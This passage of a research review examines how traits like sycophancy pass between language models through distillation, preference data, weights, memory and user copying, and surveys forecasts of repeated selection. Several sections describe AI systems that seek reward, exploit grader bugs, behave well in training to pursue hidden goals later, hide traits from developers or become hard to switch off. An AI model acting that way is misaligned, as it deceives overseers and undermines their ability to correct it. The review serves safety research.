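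Some later experiments support the view that teacher and student must share a starting model for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions. Four of the six students named the animal less often than before training, and the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern with a skill. The teacher could count letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy, and students were trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student built from the same model as the teacher gained 16.8 points, about a quarter of the gap between them, and reached about 44 per cent, while a control student stayed at 26.6 per cent. A student built from a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for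 its own control.

In the most detailed comparison, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting model makes transmission much stronger but is not strictly necessary. They used small models whose complete training history is public, so they could vary one shared property at a time. They trained students on lists of numbers under many settings and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

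| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The same-model figures are for Pythia, a family of open research models, and the last row pairs Pythia with OLMo. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often occurred after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had declined. A developer would probably reject such a student, so the effect between different models may be smaller in practice.

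A shared origin mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this method, the student writes some text, and training moves its probability for every possible next token towards the teacher's. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. They had removed mentions of bears from the text, but the teacher's probabilities could still favour animal words that the student never wrote. When they left animal names out of the calculation, much less of the preference passed on. Developers often use this kind of distillation to build small models from large ones, so filtering the text alone is poor protection against passing on unwanted traits.

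Researchers still disagree about how easily the effect occurs in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Transmission was strongest when the additional set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. Tang and colleagues found transmission when training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights, while the models Nief and colleagues mainly used had 4 to 7 billion.

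An audit can also miss an inherited trait if its prompts differ from those used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using the standard instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about animals with this instruction, but in only 12.9 per cent without it. An audit should therefore include the exact prompt format used in training as well as the one used in the product.

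It should also cover traits related to the one the developer suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to express traits similar to the teacher's, so a teacher whose favourite colour is emerald might give its student a liking for another shade of green. A student may also acquire a concept without the teacher's attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls, its student may mention owls more often without loving them. Asking the student which animals it dislikes would help to show whether it has acquired the affection too.

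If the training data are no longer available, a developer can look for the trait in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits by comparing the student's LoRA weights with directions that represent words in the original model. The method requires the weights from before and after training, so outsiders cannot use it on models they can only query.

None of these experiments tested whether people or programs would favour the trait. The researchers chose the teacher and gave it a preference, so the results are evidence of transmission only.

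### Traits that pass through preference labels

A judge can influence a student without writing any of the student's training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B model write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model served as the judge. For each list, a program calculated how much more probability the judge assigned to it when told to love a particular animal than when given a neutral instruction. The list with the largest increase became the preferred response and the one with the smallest became the rejected one.

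The researchers then trained the first model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to reproduce the preferred lists, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of each preferred list relative to the rejected one. The researchers also trained models on the reversed choices. The table shows how much more the models trained on the normal choices liked the target animal than those trained on the reversed choices, so a positive number means the judge's bias passed to the trained model.

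| Animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

In the second round, the trained models wrote new lists for the same judge. According to the paper's abstract, the trait grows stronger over repeated rounds, but this happened only with fine-tuning. With DPO, which initially had a much larger effect on cats and lions, the difference shrank for all three animals.

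Reversing the choices while keeping the same lists shows that selection caused the difference. However, the selection was unusually direct, because the program scored each list by its association with the animal. That cue is related to the familiarity that may lead judges to favour models from their own family. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that named its preferred list in writing, as LLM judges normally do. The model trained on this judge's normal choices then showed a stronger preference for the target animal than the model trained on the reversed choices on only 0 per cent of questions for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas. Chance would give about 50 per cent, so the judge's written choices did not pass on its bias.

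Evidence from a real training dataset is more relevant to deployed models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced a rise in sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B to the models that wrote its preference data. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before the DPO stage and 32 per cent afterwards.

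In about half of the 260,000 preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better. But the larger model gave in when challenged 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When the researchers reversed the labels, the rate was 0.6 per cent.

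The responses looked harmless. Only 4 per cent of the conversations in the dataset had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 examples that another method had linked to sycophancy made little difference. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset, so a developer can't remove it by reading the data and deleting the worst examples.

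DPO teaches a model whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, so the student's sycophancy depends on how much the two teachers differ in theirs. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. For each pair, they divided the preferred teacher's rate of sycophancy by the rejected teacher's and took the natural logarithm. This number accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' sycophancy. It is about 3.1 for the original pair and zero for two equally sycophantic teachers. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

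The reversed labels make this a clear case of selection as well as transmission, although nobody selected for sycophancy. The developers of OLMo 3 selected for response quality, using model size as a guide, and the larger model was also more sycophantic. A developer can test candidate teachers for unwanted traits before generating data, then choose a pair with similar rates of those traits. Using a varied pool of teachers may also help. In the other half of the dataset, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from 23 models, and training on that half alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy that the full dataset produced.

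Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that OLMo 3's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92 per cent of its later score. The two studies' different tests may account for some of the difference, since Blank and colleagues found that the wording of a challenge affects how often a model gives in.

### What a released model keeps from earlier stages

Further training can preserve, weaken or rearrange the traits a model inherits with its parent's weights. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed sycophancy through 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each running from early training to a released model. Some lineages share a base model, so they could compare models that different developers or training methods had produced from the same base.

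The test used 240 short accounts of something a person had done. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend has a deadly allergy to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint began from the same position, and they ran each account twice, once with the verdict "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then expressed the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. The test measured sycophancy as how much more likely the model was to abandon its verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. This comparison is necessary because some early checkpoints changed their verdict nearly half the time without any pressure.

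Most lineages were sycophantic before any preference training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of giving in rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, after the developers began to include instructions in the training data. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning on example responses raised it from 10 to 27 points. The typical lineage changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the release. Descendants therefore tend to keep roughly their base model's level of sycophancy, but an individual descendant can differ from its base by much more or much less than the typical amount.

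Released models mostly lose their base model's pattern of which questions make them give in to pressure from the user. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in six released models. After they accounted for how the models answered without pressure, using the base model's pattern reduced the remaining error by at most 15 per cent. Using the pattern of a sibling, a model built from the same base, reduced it by at most 44 per cent, while using the model's own checkpoint after DPO reduced it by 85 to 98 per cent. In the peanut example, one Llama-3.1 descendant's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12 to 94 per cent when the user gave an opposing opinion. A sibling's chance rose only from 49 to 60 per cent.

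The amount of training in between seems to matter. Five OLMo-3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without first learning from example responses or preference pairs. For these models, the base model's pattern removed 33 to 94 per cent of the remaining error.

For Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 48 of 240 accounts on which the released model was most sensitive to pressure. A list of the same length from the model's previous checkpoint was 90 per cent correct, or about 43 accounts. A list from a sibling was 50 per cent correct, and a random list would be about 20 per cent correct. A developer auditing a descendant can use a sibling's audit to decide where to start, but still has to test their own model on the full set of questions.

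Huang and Cai studied released checkpoints and did not train any models. Training data, methods and length often changed together between stages, so they cannot say which of these changed a trait. Post-training as a whole lowered measured sycophancy in the standard OLMo-3 7B release. This is compatible with Blank and colleagues' finding that DPO made OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic, because one stage can raise a trait that another has lowered. A rise or fall in these lineages is not by itself evidence of selection, because the study did not measure which responses the developers' signals favoured.

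A developer could test inheritance through weights directly by taking two versions of a parent model that differ mainly in the trait, training both on identical data, and measuring how much of the difference remains. If one parent agrees with mistaken users in 30 per cent of responses and the other in 10 per cent, and their descendants do so in 18 and 13 per cent respectively, a quarter of the original difference remains. The developer would need to repeat the training with several random seeds, because two runs from the same parent can also differ.

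### Prompts, memories and tools

The effect of a prompt copied word for word depends on the model that receives it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same two kinds of instruction, one to serve the group and one to serve the user's interest. Each model wrote a strategy for a game in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. They then calculated how often the strategies contributed across all possible histories of a short game.

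| Model | Told to serve the group | Told to serve the user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 60 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 58 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

The instruction worked in the intended direction in every model, but its effect on Gemini was less than half as strong as on the others, so a developer who moves a tested prompt to a new model has to retest it. A prompt's effect can also outlast the prompt if someone trains a model on the outputs it produced. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that an instruction to a teacher model works much like a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, and that a student model can learn this adjustment in its weights.

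Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can pass on traits through memory. Suppose an agent saves each conversation that a user approves and rereads a similar one before answering a new question. The agent saves the text exactly but may not follow it. In the approval example, 20 per cent of the agent's responses agree with mistaken users, but agreeing responses make up 23.1 per cent of those it saves. If it agrees 60 per cent of the time after reading an agreeing example and 10 per cent of the time after reading a correcting one, its overall rate rises from 20 to 21.5 per cent. If it replaces its memory with newly approved conversations each round, the rate settles at about 23.4 per cent. The weights don't change, so deleting the memory removes the increase.

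A developer could separate transmission from selection by giving the same questions to three agents: one with an empty memory, one with randomly saved conversations, and one with approved conversations. Replacing the agreeing examples in the random memory with correcting ones would show whether the agent follows what it reads. Comparing the random and approved memories would show whether approval favours agreement. If the agreement rates were 20 and 23.4 per cent, the developer would need about 2,300 responses for each memory to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

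Tools can also carry traits. If an agent writes a script that skips a failing security check, every agent that reuses the script will skip the check too, whatever its own tendencies. A developer can trace the flaw by searching for copies of the code. The number of copies does not show that anyone favoured the flaw, because people may have chosen the script for its speed or because it appeared first in a list. To test whether they favour the flaw, a developer could offer them two scripts that differ only in whether they run the check and record which one they keep.

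### Users who copy successful users

Users can also spread a trait by recommending a model and a way of instructing it. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, each of whom had one of the three models and one of the two kinds of instruction. Their assistants played a game in groups of either four or 64. Each user then compared results with one randomly chosen user and copied that person's model and instruction with a probability of

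1/(1 + e^(−(*b* − *a*)))

where *a* is the user's own payoff and *b* is the other person's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. A lead of 0.1 raises the probability to 52.5 per cent, and the largest possible lead raises it to 73 per cent. Users copy the set-up but not the exact strategy, so each copier receives a new strategy written by the same model under the same kind of instruction. The simulation ran for 2,000 rounds, with occasional random changes of model or instruction, and the researchers repeated it 100 times for each game and group size.

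The three games were the shared fund, a threshold game in which the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute, and a game with a shared resource that runs out if players take too much. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0 per cent (the worst possible result) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Group size | Users with the group-serving instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
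| Shared fund | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Shared fund | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Threshold | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

The rules of the shared fund explain much of the effect of group size. The fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group, so a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two units instead of one, but a player who keeps their unit does better than a contributor in the same group. Small groups also vary more in composition, and members of a group that happens to cooperate can earn enough for others to copy them.

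Without selection, random copying and random changes would leave each instruction with about half the users on average. In groups of 64, the shares were far from half, which is evidence of selection within the simulation. In small groups that shared a resource, selection acted mostly on the choice of model. Gemini had 84 per cent of users, and they were split almost evenly between the two instructions.

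Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty, the effort of switching and any reason to prefer an assistant other than its payoff. Real users may also misjudge how well other people's assistants have done. The results changed with the strength of selection, but large groups still had a greater risk of poor outcomes. A service where people share prompts could test for the same process by showing success ratings to a random half of its users. If those users copy self-serving prompts more often than the other half, the ratings help those prompts spread.

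## Forecasting the result of many rounds of selection

In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied one another for 2,000 rounds. Nobody has observed a real product for that long while its selection signal stayed the same, so long-range forecasts depend on theory. Some theories predict that selection will spread AI systems that look good but do harm, while others predict that competition will push developers towards what users want. The predictions differ mostly because the theories start from different premises, and a premise that holds for one trait may fail for another.

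### Competition and selfish traits

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a pessimistic forecast in six steps:

1. Many AI agents will exist, and they will differ, because companies and armies will adapt them to different tasks. One firm may tell its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate successful systems and reuse their training data.
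3. Some agents will spread faster than others. Usefulness helps an agent spread, but so does merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, or gaining resources and influence.
4. Competition will lead people to hand over more decisions and relax their checks, because firms and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't.
5. Evolution usually favours selfish behaviour. The conditions that make animals and people cooperate are unlikely to make AI agents cooperate with humans.
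6. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly because the number of generations matters more than elapsed time, and AI generations can be very short. He presents the conclusion as a serious risk that depends on circumstances and accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

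Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe any behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people without jobs counts as selfish. By that definition, an honest and accurate assistant could be selfish because it replaced human advisers. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach, but it also means that the conclusion does not by itself predict deception or sycophancy, which need separate evidence that they help a system spread. Hendrycks's reason to expect sycophancy is that people reward answers they believe to be right, including answers that match their own mistakes.

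Developers select AI systems on purpose, as breeders select dogs, but Hendrycks argues that they are less free than breeders to reject a dangerous trait because they have to stay competitive. If one company selects against a profitable but selfish trait, another can build agents that have it. Companies may also come to depend on an agent before they discover the trait, and a capable agent may hide it during training. He concludes that distinguishing natural from artificial selection is not useful here, since nearly all commercial AI development responds to competition. In his view, anyone who considers natural selection negligible has to show either that it will not occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, they have to show that AI systems will change slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that there will be little competition.

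This reply shows that deliberate choice does not guarantee good traits, but it does not show that competition favours bad ones. That depends on what customers, courts and regulators reward. Suppose 10 per cent of agents ignore a safety rule. If others copy these agents 5 per cent more often than the rest in each round, their share rises to 56 per cent after 50 rounds. If competition is equally strong but fines and lost customers mean that others copy them 2 per cent less often, their share falls to 3.9 per cent.

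Hendrycks's appendix also gives stricter conditions for evolution, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must itself contribute to success, and it must be passed on without "developmental bias", meaning a consistent change during transmission. In the approval example, the later training stage that turned agreeing responses into corrections introduced a bias of this kind.

Developers have so far corrected some unwanted traits as a breeder would. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, and Cursor changed the rewards that had taught Composer to avoid difficult edits. These cases count against a simple version of the forecast, but both corrections depended on somebody noticing the fault.

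### One behaviour, several motives

Hendrycks's argument covers behaviour but not motives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed motives in a 2025 essay, cited in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), on what it calls the behavioural selection model. According to the essay, selection favours a motive to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to that motive being selected. Training and release decisions depend only on what a model does, so they cannot distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour.

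Three versions of an assistant might all correct the mistaken price during training, for different reasons:

| Motive | If the grader rewards accuracy | If the grader rewards agreement | If nobody scores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate answers | Corrects the user | Corrects the user | Corrects the user |
| Get a high score | Corrects the user | Confirms the mistake | Hard to predict |
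| Win release, then pursue another goal | Corrects the user | Confirms the mistake | Does whatever serves that goal |

If the grader always rewards accuracy, all three versions get the same score and selection does not change their shares. Suppose instead that it rewards the wrong answer on 2 per cent of prompts, and a score-seeking version can tell which answer will be rewarded. That version scores 100 per cent, while the accurate one scores 98. If later use is proportional to score and 1 per cent of versions start out seeking a high score, their share rises to 7 per cent after 100 rounds and 81 per cent after 300. Eliminating the grader's errors would stop this share from rising but would not reduce it.

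Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends this reasoning to a wider family of motives. Safety researchers have long discussed reward-seekers, AI systems that want a high reward on the current training task. A model might instead want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want to be deployed regardless of its reward. Redwood Research calls the whole family fitness-seekers and argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find the others plausible too, because all of them are simple goals that lead to good results throughout training.

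Models with different goals could behave differently in the same test. A model that seeks reward may exploit a bug that raises its score, while one that seeks deployment might leave the bug alone if it predicts that the developer will discard versions that cheat. Removing every exploit from training would therefore deprive the reward-seeker of an opportunity, but would not necessarily affect the deployment-seeker.

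Simplicity is only a modest reason to expect a model to be motivated by doing well in evaluations. Having that goal gives a model almost no help in writing a working program or calculating a price, so it still has to learn those skills separately. Training might just as easily produce a collection of habits, each useful for one kind of task, that would earn the same score.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning encourages models to think about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier research in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned about its grader more often as a training run went on. The paper hypothesises that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader helps a model under almost any reward. The o3 finding fits this hypothesis, but a model might also think about the grader to work out what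 an ambiguous task requires.

The paper's own measure is more direct because it tests whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. A developer could study sycophancy this way by training one copy of an assistant on documents describing a grader that prefers agreement, and another on documents describing a grader that prefers correction. If the first copy then agreed with more of users' mistakes, the assistant's honesty would depend partly on what it expected the grader to reward.

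Redwood Research's later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, defines fitness-seeking as a family of misaligned motives centred on performing well in training and evaluations. It considers fitness-seekers safer in many ways than "classic schemers", which behave well as a strategy for pursuing other goals later. One reason may be that developers can still influence a fitness-seeker by changing what they score. Redwood Research still describes ways fitness-seeking could lead to humans losing power, but says this analysis is speculative.

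### Simulating beliefs that pass the test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examined what happens when developers select models by test scores that only partly reflect real value. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. The test score shows how well the belief does in an alignment test. The true value is positive if the belief does good and negative if it does harm. A deceptive belief has a positive test score and a negative true value.

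A test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's result is the average score of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly the question activates them. If *F* is the model's average result over all questions, its chance of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to e^(β*F*) and does not depend directly on true value. This formula has the same form as the earlier one for reinforcement learning, and β again sets the strength of selection.

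In the simplest version, scores and values follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation ρ, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The share of all beliefs that are harmful but have positive scores is 25 per cent when scores are unrelated to value, 16.7 per cent when the correlation between them is 0.5, and 10.2 per cent when it is 0.8. Half of all beliefs have positive scores, so even at a correlation of 0.8, about one in five of the beliefs with positive scores is harmful.

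Eicher ran 50 simulations at each setting. With a correlation of zero, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25 per cent to an average of 34.7 per cent, because selection removed beliefs with poor scores whether or not they were harmful. With a perfect correlation, the share fell to zero. The final true value was −0.028 at zero correlation and 0.398 at perfect correlation, but the final test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so a developer who saw only the test score could not have distinguished the best outcome from the worst.

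The strength of selection had little effect on the final result. Across the settings of β, the final share of deceptive beliefs was between 19.0 and 21.4 per cent and the final true value was between 0.174 and 0.227. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner. In this version, children are exact copies of their parents, so selection can only choose among the models that existed at the start. This version therefore provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which keeps producing new responses.

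### Does deception triple?

A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have an average true value of 0.7 and deceptive ones an average of −0.7, but both have an average test score of 0.7. Neutral beliefs have an average true value of 0.1 and an average test score of 0.2. When the deceptive cluster made up 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, the final deceptive ratio was 31.8 per cent, a result Eicher calls troubling.

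The 10 per cent covers only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, whereas the 31.8 per cent covers every belief with a positive score and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. Many neutral beliefs meet the second definition from the start, because their average value is only slightly above zero.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the other 90 per cent of beliefs are split equally between the benign and neutral clusters, and that scores and values vary independently within each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 24 per cent of the initial beliefs would then already count as deceptive, 12 points of them from the neutral cluster, so the rise to 31.8 per cent would be about eight points instead of 22. The starting figure stays between 23 and 26 per cent for any standard deviation from 0.3 to 1. Selection probably increased deception in this simulation by about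 a third, rather than threefold.

The clusters also determine much of the result in advance. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average score, so the test removes neutral beliefs but cannot distinguish helpful beliefs from harmful ones. When the three clusters start about equal, the final true value is close to zero, as expected if selection keeps equal numbers of benign and deceptive beliefs.

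### Mutation, changing tests and better evaluators

Eicher then added mutation, which randomly replaces some of a child's beliefs. With strong selection (β = 15), the final test score rose from 0.698 without mutation to 0.962 with it, because mutation supplied new high-scoring beliefs in each generation. True value did not improve. With mutation, it was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs in a similar experiment (a standard deviation of 0.125).

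The last set of simulations compared possible remedies with a common baseline, with 53 runs for each. In one, evaluators replaced test questions to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. In another, the correlation between score and value gradually rose, to represent evaluators getting better at recognising harm. A combined version used both and added mutation. The table shows the change from the baseline.

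| Remedy | Test score | True value | Deceptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tests | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 | Not reported |
| Better evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 (not significant) | −0.044 |
| Both, plus mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Changing only the tests made the outcome worse. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may disrupt the population until it adapts. Better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which could discourage a company that competes on those scores.

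The combined version raised true value by far more than the first two effects added together (−0.060 + 0.048 = −0.012). Mutation may explain the difference, since better evaluators can achieve more when there are new beliefs to select. But Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so the simulation does not show which combination is responsible. In the paper's conclusion, Eicher claims that the combined version significantly improved test scores, although the paper's own test found no difference from the baseline.

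A more basic limit is that the simulation assumes evaluators improve without explaining how. It also assumes that only the test affects reproduction, so a harmful belief never loses a model any customers. The optimistic theories start by changing this second assumption.

### When competing models cancel each other's biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can do well with several misaligned models. Their central condition is that some weighted average of the models' preferences, plus a constant, is within a small error ε of the user's own. Preferences are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the condition must hold for every action the user could take and every state of the world.

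Their example is a doctor who consults AI models made by rival drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to the patient and drug B is worth 0.5. The model from A's maker values prescribing A at 0.7 and B at 0.4, while the model from B's maker values them at 0.5 and 0.6. Neither model shares the doctor's preferences, and the second favours the worse drug. But the two models' values average to 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, exactly what the drugs are worth to the patient.

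The proof depends on what each company would gain by telling the truth. If the doctor were prescribing B, A's maker could raise its payoff from 0.4 to 0.7 by having its model reveal the evidence for A. That situation is therefore not an equilibrium, a state in which no company can gain by changing only its own model. More generally, in an equilibrium no company would gain if its model gave the user the best possible information. The companies' preferences average out to the user's, so the user would not gain much either. Collina and colleagues show that the user loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned model.

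This result also requires the user to know how each deployed model behaves, consult all of them and respond in the best possible way. A perfectly aligned model must be able to teach her which action is best. Collina and colleagues relax some of these conditions in other versions. In one, the user reports her beliefs honestly and chooses imperfectly. In another, she evaluates every model and then uses only the one that benefits her most.

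Sycophancy could break the central condition because every model may have the same bias. Suppose a correction is worth 0.6 to a mistaken user and a confirmation is worth 0.4, but every company values the correction at 0.6 and the confirmation at 0.7 because flattered users return more often. Averaging does not remove a preference that all the companies share. Even with the most favourable weights, the theorem allows the user to lose the full difference in value between correction and confirmation, so it gives this user no protection. Cheng and colleagues found that models from several developers affirmed users' actions more often than people did on average, which makes such a shared bias plausible.

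Collina and colleagues tested the central condition on real models. In one experiment, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while up to 100 rephrased versions of the prompt stood in for the misaligned AI models. A weighted combination of their judgements matched the "human" substantially better than any single version did. This setup favours the theory, because rephrasing one prompt is likely to produce varied errors around the same target. A test with real opinion polls is more convincing, because a combination of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any individual model's answers did across a wide range of questions. Neither test shows that the companies would have commercial reasons to offset one another's biases.

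The trial-period version also assumes that the user chooses the model that benefits her most, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people trusted the flattering model more. The simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* also chose according to what persuaded them. Competition for approval can therefore favour different models from competition to provide real benefit.

### Users who trust or check

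*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who interact over several rounds. Developers choose whether to build safe or unsafe AI. Users can check which they got, but checking lowers their payoff, and the model treats trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others check every round and stop using the product after an unsafe one. Of the two remaining groups, one relaxes after three safe rounds in a row and the other gives up on the product after three unsafe ones. Both then check only a quarter of the time.

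In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 from each round of use and pays 0.5 to make the product safe. Suppose the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1. With users who never check, a developer earns 3.9 a round from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one. With users who check, an unsafe product makes money only in the first of ten rounds and so averages 0.39 a round, while a safe one still earns 3.5. If the remaining users always adopt, safety becomes more profitable once about 11 per cent of users check.

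Once products are safe, a user who checks them bears a cost and gets the same product as everyone else, so people who copy successful users will gradually stop checking. When too few users check, unsafe development becomes profitable again. With a checking cost of 0.5, Bashir and colleagues found repeated cycles of safety and danger. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products and adoption collapsed. When the cost was low, developers quickly became safe. But the penalty in these runs was below the cost of safety, so the safe outcome is not permanently stable if checking has any cost.

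Their analysis identifies three simple outcomes that can last:

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Unsafe AI that nobody uses | Unsafe AI leaves users worse off than no AI |
| Unsafe AI that everyone uses | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the penalty is less than the cost of safety |
| Safe AI that everyone uses | The penalty is greater than the cost of safety |

The outcomes in the first and third rows can both be stable under the same conditions, in which case the starting point determines which one occurs. A mildly sycophantic assistant probably fits the second row. Its users would be better off with an honest one, but they still gain enough from its help to keep using it, so the developer faces little risk that they will leave the market.

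Safe development survived at higher checking costs when users learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Bashir and colleagues simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by trial and error. Occasional random experiments kept some users checking, and safe development largely survived at a checking cost of 1 but collapsed at 2. When users and developers experimented ten times as often, 56 per cent of developers were still building safely at a cost of 2. Faster learning reduced safe development, because users gave up checking sooner.

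In the model, a check always reveals whether the product is safe. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out differences in users' ability to investigate and incidents that only some people can see. A programmer may be able to check code by running it for a few seconds. Someone whose assistant has just told them that they were right in a quarrel could check by asking the other person, but may see no reason to do so.

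### Why the forecasts differ

The four formal or verbal theories of repeated selection make different assumptions about what happens to a system that does harm without looking harmful.

| Theory | What makes a system spread | Effect of hidden harm on its spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Success in competition | Can help, if the harm gives an advantage |
| Eicher | Test score | None |
| Collina and colleagues | Companies' choices, given a well-informed user | A rival can gain by revealing the truth |
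| Bashir and colleagues | Income from use, minus penalties | Loses income if users check |

Several of these assumptions can be true of one product. A coding assistant's broken commands are easy to check, so they should become rarer under the trust-or-check model. A security flaw that appears a month later may have no effect on selection in the meantime, as in Eicher's simulation. If the assistant recommends its own company's paid services, competitors have a reason to expose the bias. They have much less reason to expose flattery if their own models also benefit from it.

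A forecast can reverse if users discover the harm in time. In the earlier approval example, agreement started at 20 per cent and users approved half of the corrections. That forecast could reverse if some users who approved an agreeing response later found the mistake and withdrew their approval, and the developer recorded this before selecting.

| Approving users who discover the mistake | Approval of agreeing responses | Share of agreeing responses after 10 rounds |
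|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 61% |
| 10% | 54% | 35% |
| One in six | 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 45% | 8% |

Selection favours agreement if fewer than one in six of these users discover the mistake, and correction if more do. The discovery rate will vary by subject. A shopkeeper who relied on the wrong price may notice when the day's takings fall short, whereas someone with a false belief about a friend may never find out. A single forecast for sycophancy across all conversations could be wrong for both, so a developer should estimate the discovery rate separately for each kind of question.

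## Changing what is selected and checking that it worked

A developer who finds that a signal favours an unwanted trait can intervene at several stages. The table lists the main options in the order a team would usually reach them.

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Penalise agreement in the training reward | A simpler version reduced sycophancy; the minimal version is a mathematical result |
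| Collect feedback after the consequences are known | Tested in simulation and with 200 people |
| Let behaviour tests block a release | In use at OpenAI |
| Reserve random traffic and exclude models that fail a threshold | Proposals, based on routing research |
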